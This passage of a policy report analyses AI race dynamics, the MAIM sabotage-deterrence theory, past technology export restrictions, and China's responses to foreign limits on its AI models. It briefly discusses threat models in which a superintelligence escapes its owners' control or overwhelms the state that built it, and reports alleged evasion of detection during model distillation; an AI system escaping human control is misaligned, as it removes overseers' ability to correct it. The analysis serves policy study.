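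Having fewer teams can increase the risk. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and they rarely win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a rival would attack a project that seeks dominance, and not just try to outrun it. They argue that a superintelligence would put every state at risk if its owners lost control of it, and would let the owners dominate everyone else if they kept control. A rival that could disable the project before completion would therefore do so, and a state that foresaw this would not start. They believe this standoff already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states refrain from attacking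 because each could destroy the other in return. They describe measures that escalate from espionage to covert interference, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, though they think strikes would probably be unnecessary.

If they are right, backing one dominant developer is self-defeating, because a government that gathers its chips in one project also creates one obvious target. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

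The historical evidence for sabotage is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The original Manhattan Project provoked Soviet espionage and then a Soviet bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack.

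The theory has drawn criticism, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the changes MAIM needs to meet the conditions for deterrence. One condition is that a rival must discover a dangerous project in time to stop it. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what runs inside. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, which could begin in a building that also serves ordinary customers. They answer that most companies are easy to spy on, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a project complied, though they call this idea speculative.

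Deterrence also needs a clear red line, which is harder to draw for gradual AI progress than for a missile launch. Under MAIM, a state can expect an attack whenever any rival believes that the state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk. A government planning a merger could not know whether the merger itself, a large purchase of chips or a particular training run would trigger one. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on escalation steps and to separate destabilising projects from everyday AI services. That would help, but states would still have to negotiate it, and a national champion that did both kinds of work would make the separation harder.

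The threat must also be credible, but attacking a nuclear power's most important project could start a war. The reply is that a rival can begin with covert measures, some of which leave few signs. However, an unnoticed attack doesn't deter the target, whose engineers might blame a failed training run on their own mistakes and start again. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which is in tension with their preference for attacks that are hard to detect. If the target then secured itself against hackers, its rival would be left with the physical strikes that the theory is supposed to make unnecessary.

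On this evidence, a rival would probably spy on a single national project and speed up its own work. Sabotage is possible, but the argument for expecting it is based on how states ought to reason, and governments have backed away from similar attacks before.

### Whether racing is a trap

Katzke and Futerman give a similar warning, but they accept, for the sake of argument, what advocates of a race believe. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. A nuclear-armed rival would then have reason to stop an American project by force, because the project would threaten to make the rival's deterrent useless.

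A rival would hold back from attacking only if it did not grasp the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if it expected to win the race. But if rivals do not grasp the stakes, the United States has no one to race. A project of the required scale is unlikely to stay secret. A rival that expects to win must be so close behind that nobody has time for safety work. Preventing espionage would stop a rival from keeping pace with stolen research, but it would also make the rival more tempted to attack.

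Winning would bring other dangers. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm the state that built it. It would have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. If those controls worked, the few people in charge of the AI would have enormous power over their own country.

Advocates often reply that racing is bad but unavoidable, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p expects 10p from restraint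 and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, so fairly weak assurances would be enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on the value of racing while the rival holds back. If that is worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will too. If it is worth more than 10, racing is always better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning alone is worth little because of the risks of war, loss of control and domestic upheaval. Leaders who expect to avoid those dangers would value it much more, and nobody has measured what leaders expect.

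Even a government that sees the danger may race if it distrusts its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe might be, because finishing first brings such a large advantage over finishing second.

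Katzke and Futerman propose verification as the remedy. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence projects would be easier to check than limits on AI in general, because such projects need huge, recognisable data centres that civilian services do not. This advantage would shrink if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power. The proposal is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races riskier. In their model, teams are tempted to cut corners when they learn how close a competitor is, whereas an inspector would report that no forbidden project exists.

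### The best case for centralising

Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad", but it stresses how uncertain this is. It expects a merger to make China speed up and try harder to steal weights, which would cancel much of the hoped-for lead. Its main objection is to the domestic effects of having no competing project. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose abuse, and a small group could more easily keep the best systems for itself or use them to seize power. The public would probably also get worse access to advanced AI. A government could write checks into the project's charter, but it could remove them more easily than it could remove real competitors.

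Forethought lists the ways its judgement could be wrong, and together they make a good case for merging. Perhaps only one project can be adequately protected from theft, and regulation may not stop several companies from cutting corners. China might lack the chips to speed up, in which case merging would produce a longer lead and more time for safety. A carefully designed project might also sell its services widely and remain accountable.

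Whether to back one dominant developer also depends on how serious the threat from AI itself is. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. That trade works only if China does not respond by racing harder, and Forethought and its critics can only guess whether it would.

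Some designs would capture part of the benefit with less concentration. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing models, but a central body would have to approve each significantly more capable one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores another option, in which governments build AGI together. Including the rival in such a project would give it the least reason for alarm, but the two sides are racing because they lack the trust that a joint project would require.

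### What governments have actually done

A prominent official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. On 19 November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, the first of 32 recommendations in its annual report, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission emphasised partnerships between government and industry but did not set out a specific investment strategy, so its programme could have involved many companies. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise a more extreme version, in which the government sends chips and top researchers to a compound in the desert.

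The commission can only make recommendations. Katzke and Futerman wrote the following month that the idea had not yet much influenced American military or industrial policy. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025 and found a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China. By August 2026, one of them, Michael Kuiken, was promoting a different priority. That month he called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation in a new report on China's use of data.

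Chinese comment on the commission reveals little about how Beijing would react to such a project. The Shanghai news site Guancha, in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), called the commission hawkish. It also quoted the analyst Denis Simon, who said that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Neither remark concerned the 2024 proposal. No one has publicly tied a Chinese or allied countermeasure to the proposal, but a recommendation is a much weaker provocation than a funded project would be.

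The central predictions about backing one dominant developer rest on argument alone. Nobody has observed whether merging a country's laboratories makes their weights safer, lengthens the country's lead or reduces corner-cutting, or whether rivals respond with sabotage or mergers of their own.

The available evidence suggests that the United States and China both still rely on several developers. Washington's directive of June 2026 singled out Anthropic for restriction, not support. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) urged the United States to "Build the American Alternative". An annex to the report covers state support for more than one Chinese AI developer. This evidence does not rule out a secret arrangement, or a large contract that favours one company in practice.

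Europe is harder to judge because Mistral is its only developer near the top of the open-weight rankings. Public investment in Mistral, or a preference for its products, would make it a national champion. But France or the European Union would be backing a dominant developer in the strict sense only if they also reserved public computing power for Mistral or barred other companies from training large models.

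## What earlier technology restrictions led to

Four past restrictions on strategic technologies are old enough to show how other states and companies responded. In three, the United States controlled foreigners' access to encryption, satellite navigation and commercial satellites, all technologies in which it led. In the fourth, several countries shut the Chinese equipment maker Huawei out of their mobile networks.

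### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. After the Second World War the US government treated encryption products as munitions. Exporters needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, as Diffie and Landau recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products faster if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The government's own standard used 56-bit keys, which were about 65,000 times harder to break because each extra bit doubles the work.

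Foreign companies took advantage of the restrictions. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within four years it had half of Europe's internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies had lost a much larger business because of a limit on one feature. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) takes this example from a US advisory subcommittee. The paper also counts 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Some foreign sellers advertised that American products came with red tape and weak protection.

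An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of that survey. The increase also includes products that the researchers had missed before, and they didn't update the American half of their list. Their figures show that foreign buyers had plenty of alternatives by 1999, but not how many existed because of the export rules.

Allied governments responded too. In 1997 Swedish officials discovered that a feature in their version of the American program Lotus Notes apparently made it easy for the US government to read documents. In May 1999 the US attorney general asked Germany to restrict exports of open-source encryption software, whose code anyone can read and change. On 2 June the German cabinet instead adopted *Cornerstones of German Encryption Policy* (1999), which supported open standards and systems developed in the market. That November a German ministry gave 318,000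 marks, about $170,000, to the developers of the open-source program GNU Privacy Guard, according to Wayner's *Germany Awards Grant for Encryption* (1999).

The United States raised its encryption export limit from 40 to 56 bits in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128. On 14 January 2000, about eight years after the 40-bit agreement, it issued rules that let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private buyers abroad after a technical review. The European Union went further in June, freeing exports among its members and close partners, and the United States followed in July.

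Nobody knows how much US export controls on encryption cost American companies. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) put the uncertainty in the size of the affected market at a factor of more than 100. Industry groups variously cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue at risk, and up to $60 billion of exposed computer sales in 2000. Lost sales are hard to count because a customer who never invites an American bid may be avoiding export licences or just high prices. When a seller loses an order for office software because of its encryption, it is also unclear whether to count the price of the whole product or only the value of the encryption feature.

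The encryption export rules also weakened security for Americans. Most companies did not want to build a strong version for home and a weak one for export, so many sold the weak one everywhere. Some of that code was still in use fifteen years after the rules ended. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that in April 2015, 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites with secure connections still accepted one kind of export-grade encryption, which an attacker could force a visitor's browser to use.

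Strong encryption would almost certainly have spread without the controls. Diffie and Landau give most of the credit to the internet, which created a huge demand for secure communication, and to open-source software, which had no single manufacturer for officials to license. Court cases over free speech, a bill in Congress and the military's wish to buy ordinary commercial software added to the pressure to relax the controls. LinuxSecurity's *A Short History of the GNU Privacy Guard* includes a simpler account from the software's developers, who had an obvious interest in it. In their version, Washington had to weaken its own rules because it failed to change Germany's mind.

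American officials disagreed that the controls had backfired. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, they maintained that other countries' reactions had not made the controls ineffective and that allies still followed the US position. They were assessing their own policy, but they had some evidence. In December 1998, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, had agreed to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits. Diffie and Landau think European cooperation broke down soon afterwards, when reports emerged that an American-led surveillance network might be spying for commercial gain. Even so, they judge that export controls had held back the spread of encryption for forty of their fifty years.

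### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) belongs to the US military. Until May 2000 the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so civilian receivers could be off by about 100 metres. The military could also deny the signal in a crisis, and foreign users had only American assurances that it would not.

European countries built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although the United States had never cut them off from GPS. The European Commission proposed it on 10 February 1999. A summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the Commission's main strategic concern as dependence on systems outside European control. President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, before Europe had committed to building Galileo, but the project continued. This suggests that the risk of losing access to GPS mattered more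 than the poor signal.

Washington then tried to limit Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers asking them to keep it off the frequencies planned for a new military GPS signal. The letter, quoted in SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*, also asked whether Galileo would have military features. The Commission answered that the request seemed mainly meant to protect an American monopoly on secure navigation, according to Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*. It wanted an encrypted service that would keep working for police and defence forces if others were denied. President Chirac warned that Europeans who abandoned such projects risked "vassal status", according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

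Those fears about military use were largely American. In July 2002, a British minister told Parliament that two senior Pentagon officials had raised Galileo with his department and that no European country had raised its military implications (Hansard, 2002). EU transport ministers failed to agree on the project in December 2001 but approved its development in March 2002. American pressure did not stop them and may have helped Galileo's supporters. In 2004, the US and the EU settled the frequency dispute and agreed to make their systems compatible.

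Galileo took far longer than its planners expected. The early budget was 3.4 billion euros, much of it meant to come from private companies. In *Galileo at a Cross-road* (2007), the European Commission asked governments for a political decision on how to proceed, as talks with those companies were failing, and taxpayers took over the cost. Europe continued to rely on GPS for the almost eighteen years between the proposal and Galileo's first services in December 2016, by which time spending was heading past 10 billion euros.

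China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, which reached global coverage in 2020. It also tried to join Europe's system, Galileo, pledging 200 million euros in 2003, but the Europeans would not share the encrypted service. Chinese accounts often trace BeiDou to 1996, when the army supposedly lost track of missiles it had fired near Taiwan and blamed the United States for disrupting GPS. Nobody has confirmed the story, and China had already approved the first BeiDou satellites in 1994. As a military rival of the United States, China would very probably have wanted its own system whatever Washington promised.

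Europe's decision to build Galileo is harder to explain by military need alone. Gleason (2009), in *Galileo*, compares power, pride and profit as competing explanations, and the project's supporters appealed to all three. Europe's space industry wanted the work, and the European Commission wanted a flagship project. Canada and Australia faced the same theoretical risk of being denied access but built no independent system. Dependence on an ally gave Europe a reason to build its own, but wealth, industry and political ambition probably determined whether it did.

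### Commercial satellites

In the 1990s American satellite makers often used Chinese rockets, which were cheap. After several of those rockets failed, engineers from two of the satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped to investigate. Congress concluded that the engineers had given China useful missile knowledge. From March 1999 Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's much stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The new rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China. They also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so one controlled component put an entire European satellite under American licensing.

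European companies responded by designing satellites without American parts. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, began to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which it could sell to China or launch there without US approval. One of them, Chinasat 6B, was launched on a Chinese rocket in 2007, eight years after the US export rules changed. Because a private company could make money from the restriction, no European government had to retaliate.

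American officials later established that some of the supposedly uncontrolled parts had needed a licence. The company gave up the product line by 2013, and the American supplier Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle charges over its exports. Congress had meanwhile allowed the president to loosen the rules. Control over exports of most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department in November 2014, more than fifteen years after the department had lost it, but exports to China remained banned.

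American companies certainly lost business, but estimates of how much vary. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted looser rules, put lost satellite revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, companies attributed to the rules about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

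Estimates of market share vary as much, partly because they use different starting years and count different things. One common estimate is that the American share of satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. That period starts four years before the restriction, so the figures combine the effect of the rules with any earlier trend. Customers worldwide ordered only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could move the share by several points.

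Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because European manufacturers were merging and catching up technically, and demand for satellites collapsed with the telecoms bust after 2000. But ITAR-free satellites are good evidence that the restriction provoked at least some response, because nobody would have designed or advertised a product as free of a rule that did not exist.

### Huawei

Chinese state banks helped Huawei grow by lending its customers money on terms that no profit-seeking company could match, a Samsung executive told British lawmakers. Sharma (2026) recounts this in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* and notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a Huawei backdoor for state espionage. Governments banned the company because of what it might do in a conflict or under orders from Beijing.

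Australia acted early, in August 2018, by excluding from its 5G mobile networks any supplier likely to be subject to a foreign government's orders. This ruled out Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE. China protested, but it did not impose large trade measures until 2020, after Australia had called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. The measures included duties of about 80 per cent on barley and up to 218 per cent on wine, as well as informal barriers to coal and other goods. In November 2020 Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances that included the Huawei ban. The ban was probably one cause of the trade measures, but the long delay and the dispute over the inquiry make it impossible to say how much it contributed. China removed the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024, while Australia kept its ban.

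On 20 October 2020, Sweden's telecoms regulator barred operators from using Huawei or ZTE equipment in new 5G networks and gave them until January 2025 to remove existing equipment from those companies. China's foreign ministry told Sweden to reverse the decision or risk harm to Swedish companies in China. Ericsson, the Swedish network equipment manufacturer, had large sales in China and lobbied Swedish ministers against the ban.

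Ericsson lost business in China within nine months. Its sales in mainland China fell by 2.5 billion kronor in the second quarter of 2021 compared with a year earlier. In a large 5G tender that July, China Mobile and its partner gave Ericsson about 2 per cent of the work, down from about 11 per cent in the previous year's round. Nokia, whose home country, Finland, had not banned Huawei, went from nothing to about 4 per cent. Chinese operators' usual preference for Chinese suppliers cannot explain why Ericsson lost most of its share while Nokia gained some. The fall in sales hurt Ericsson's Chinese business but was modest for the company as a whole, at under 5 per cent of its worldwide sales of 54.9 billion kronor that quarter.

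Several other countries restricted Huawei and met little more than protest.

| Country | Restriction | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | August 2018: excluded high-risk suppliers from 5G without naming Huawei | Protest, then heavy trade measures in 2020 after a further dispute |
| New Zealand | November 2018: security agency blocked one operator's plan to use Huawei in 5G | Protest; the two countries signed an upgraded trade agreement in January 2021 |
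| Japan | December 2018: purchasing rules kept Huawei out of government systems without naming it | Protest; no known trade measure in return |
| United Kingdom | July 2020: banned new purchases for 5G and ordered removal by the end of 2027 | Public warnings; no trade measures on the Australian scale |
| Sweden | October 2020: barred Huawei and ZTE by name | Warning, then the loss of Ericsson's contracts |

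Britain named Huawei in its restrictions and suffered little retaliation, while Australia avoided naming it and suffered a great deal, so diplomatic wording does not explain how harshly China responded. Unlike the others, Sweden had a national company that sold the same product in China, so China could target Sweden precisely and give that company's work to Chinese suppliers. Australia had other disputes with China and exported goods that China could buy elsewhere, but China did not restrict Australian iron ore because its steel mills needed it. Five countries are too few to prove any of this, but the pattern fits the idea that governments retaliate where doing so does them little harm.

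Countries that acted late paid the direct costs of removing Chinese equipment. Sharma reports that the US Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove it from rural networks, then had to find another $3 billion after approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. Six years later the work was still unfinished. Huawei remained the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment.

Some governments hedged even without a ban. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network. The government later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

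### How open weights differ

Encryption is the closest of the four comparisons because encryption software, like model weights, is information that people can easily copy. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad in the early 1990s despite US export rules, and when MIT Press published its code as a book, the US government did not challenge the publication in court. A government that tried to stop its citizens from downloading published weights could face the same difficulty. Sharma also doubts that an American download ban would be lawful.

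But a withheld AI model is harder to replace than encryption software was. A few programmers with ordinary computers and published mathematics could write a good encryption program, and $170,000 from the German government was a useful contribution. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of scarce chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the graphics processors used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 of these cloud regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Hundreds of foreign encryption products appeared despite the rules, but only a few countries could build an equally good replacement for a withheld model. AI models also become outdated sooner. One that nobody updates falls behind within months, while an encryption program that was secure in 1999 was still useful five years later.

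The difference in computing power should shrink for people who only want to run models. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This drop makes existing weights more useful to a country that has lost its supplier, but it doesn't help much with training the next generation of models.

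GPS is much more like a closed model than an open one, because its operator can switch it off. Europe's reaction to it therefore probably overstates how urgently a government would respond to restrictions on open weights. Galileo's builders also had a fixed goal, since a navigation system accurate to about a metre is good enough for most purposes. AI models keep improving, so a country that spent eighteen years matching today's best one would have wasted its money.

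Another difference is that a government owns GPS, whereas private companies make most AI models. These companies can lobby against a restriction, as Ericsson did in Sweden, or publish their weights before it takes effect. They can also go out of business. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that most frontier laboratories carry a level of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate, and that market forces, as well as governments, could interrupt supply. A country may therefore build an alternative because it doubts a company's finances, and outside observers could easily mistake this for a response to a foreign restriction.

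Satellites are built from traceable physical parts, which allowed the US to apply its export controls even to European satellites designed to be ITAR-free. The closest equivalent in AI is the chip a model runs on, and the 2025 US diffusion rule tried to use chips in the same way to control models trained abroad.

American politicians already compare Chinese models to Huawei. Sharma notes that seven senators cited the removal programme when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise the models. She thinks the comparison fails for weights that users have already downloaded. It works better for the cloud services, chips, training courses and loans that Chinese companies sell alongside the models, and above all for the next release. For now, a ministry could switch to an American model within months, much faster than it could replace thousands of radio masts. If engineers and software come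 to depend on one family of models, switching will get harder.

Sweden's experience applies only partly to AI models. Beijing could punish Ericsson because the company sold a great deal to Chinese operators. The leading American closed models are not officially available in China, so a country that restricts Chinese open-weight models has few AI sales there for Beijing to target. Its carmakers, farmers or chip companies might be more exposed.

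### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Writers on AI policy return to these four cases because something dramatic happened in each, so the cases overstate how often restrictions provoke a serious response. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 technology restrictions provoked one. If historians remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, then 8 of the 17 remembered restrictions provoked a serious response. A reader who knew only those 17 would conclude that the chance is nearly one in two, when it was one in ten.

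Some parts of the well-known cases are rarely discussed, such as the decades in which encryption controls caused little trouble, or New Zealand's decision on Huawei. Routine licensing gets even less attention. In fiscal year 2000, most of which fell under the looser rules, American officials processed 1,094 applications to export encryption and refused only nine, worth about $3 million in total.

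The record also omits restrictions that governments dropped after a private warning, as Drezner's point about quiet concessions implies. This biases the record in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which omission is larger. The four cases are good evidence of how responses work and how long they take, but not of how likely the next restriction is to provoke one.

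## How China has answered foreign limits on its models

Governments began limiting the use of Chinese AI models only in January 2025, so this section can examine nearly every important case, including those in which little happened. By late November 2026, China's government had protested against most of these limits and threatened to act several times, but had announced no costly measure in response. Over the same period, it answered American chip controls, tariffs and blacklists with export bans.

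The table separates public objections, promises to act and measures in force. It leaves out restrictions that concerned only chips.

| Foreign measure or threat | Protest | Threat | Costly measure in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025: US diffusion rule on chips and closed weights | US policy is a "stumbling block" for other countries | "Resolute actions" | None known |
| January and February 2025: limits on DeepSeek in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea | Governments are stretching the idea of national security | A general promise to protect Chinese companies | None known |
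| December 2025: US defence act orders DeepSeek off Pentagon systems | No separate reply known | None known | None known |
| July 2026: US officials threaten sanctions over distillation | "AI hegemony" | "All necessary measures" if the US does substantial harm | None known |
| 19 October 2026: US publishes an order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Discrimination and abuse of national security | "All necessary measures" | None known |
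| 19 October 2026: US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secrets | An "egregious" act | "Necessary measures" | None in force; draft rules a week later |
| 20 November 2026: Reuters reports a US plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | The US is politicising technology | A general promise to protect Chinese companies | None known |

The closest thing to an exception came in June 2026, when China imposed its export and purchasing bans two weeks after the Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. But the Pentagon's list did not stop the public from using Chinese models, and Alibaba and Baidu sell much besides AI, so the bans are better evidence of how Beijing responds to pressure on large Chinese companies in general.

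### The diffusion rule and the first limits on DeepSeek

China's foreign ministry responded to the US diffusion rule within a day. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, promised to protect Chinese companies and said the rule raised fears of a new cold war in technology, according to SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. The commerce ministry objected to the controls on model parameters as well as chips, and said the rule would interfere with other countries' ordinary trade with China.

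China took no known countermeasures, and the United States withdrew the rule four months later. The part about model weights never bound anyone, so China had little to retaliate for.

In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, published in March 2025, the Financial Times columnist June Yoon wrote that retaliation had "seemed certain", but that companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were instead giving away powerful models. Yoon treats this as a strategy in which outside developers improve the open models at their own expense, and free models of similar quality make it harder for American companies to charge for theirs. On this reading, open release was a reply to American restrictions that could hurt American companies without any action by the Chinese government.

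The timing counts against a direct link to the diffusion rule. DeepSeek released R1, the model that began the wave, in the same month as the rule, so it must have started training the model earlier. American chip controls date from 2022 and could have influenced the strategy, but a company with little money for marketing and few foreign customers also has ordinary reasons to publish its weights. Yoon expected that the companies might later restrict access to earn revenue, and that Beijing might want tighter control. By October 2026 the government had proposed export licences for the most advanced weights.

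R1's success also led to the first limits on a Chinese model. At the end of January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data because it found the company's answers about privacy inadequate. Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek, and Australia removed it from federal systems on 4 February. Several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers. In mid-February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's data-protection regulator raised concerns. The company revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April.

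Beijing responded mildly to the restrictions on DeepSeek. In early February, the foreign ministry said that China never asks companies to collect or store data illegally, and it accused governments of politicizing trade and technology. China is not publicly known to have imposed trade penalties on Italy, Australia or South Korea over DeepSeek. It could still do so, since it put heavy pressure on Australian exports two years after Australia's Huawei ban. Taiwan is harder to judge because Beijing constantly puts pressure on it for other reasons.

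These limits did little harm to DeepSeek because they applied only to government devices or to how the company handled personal data. Anyone in the four places could still download the weights and run them privately. In South Korea, the only visible response came from DeepSeek, which accommodated the restrictions.

American states acted at about the same time. On 11 February 2025, Virginia became the third state, after Texas and New York, to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also covered contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that would also cover other Chinese models.

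In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence act to order DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models applies through the government's own purchasing. The act contains many other provisions that Beijing dislikes, so even an angry reply to it would be little evidence of how Beijing views the DeepSeek order.

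### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

In 2026 the dispute moved from data security to alleged theft through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers use distillation widely, often on their own models, but the leading American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way. In February Anthropic said it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. It said the exchanges came through hundreds of fraudulent accounts and targeted skills such as reasoning, coding and using software tools.

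Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The following week Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and had switched between several access methods to avoid detection. He also accused the company of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and of using others in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that financial sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Moonshot denied the charge and credited changes to K3's architecture, according to NDTV.

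The public evidence is too thin to settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic's February figures, if accurate, show that Moonshot was collecting Claude's outputs, but they predate Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, only about five weeks before K3 was announced. MOFCOM argued against the accusation by citing the short interval between Chinese and American releases. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Moonshot copied the whole model from Fable 5, since a model of K3's size takes months to train. But a developer can train a nearly finished model on another's outputs in much less time, so the interval doesn't rule out that Moonshot did this.

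On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, China's commerce ministry replied to the threat of sanctions. It called the accusations groundless and "typical acts of AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited American start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off access to those models. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that "substantially harm China's interests".

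The condition of substantial harm gives Beijing room to do nothing, because the ministry did not say how much harm would be substantial and the threat of sanctions had not yet caused any. Sanctions could have caused a great deal of harm, since placing Moonshot on the Entity List could have cut the company off from the American chips, software and cloud services it might need for K3's successor. K3 itself would have remained available because anyone could already download it.

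The United States increased the pressure in September but did not impose that penalty. Three agencies, including the FBI, issued an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in connection with industrial-scale distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

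China became less cooperative on trade that summer, but with so many disputes in progress, there is no good reason to trace its tighter export approvals or its later countermeasures to Kimi K3. Browne (2026) reported in *Trade tensions mount ahead of Trump-Xi summit* that by 4 August China was tightening approvals for exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The United States had just raised tariffs, added dozens of companies to its forced-labour blacklist and banned new Chinese humanoid robots. The five countermeasures China announced later in August responded to other American restrictions, such as those on drones and routers.

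### The order to remove DeepSeek

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order removing DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The DHS secretary had signed it on 24 July, and the restrictions had taken effect that month, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Washington had already imposed this restriction when China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) condemned American threats on 27 July. Beijing presumably did not know about the order then, so its silence about it before October was probably not a sign of restraint.

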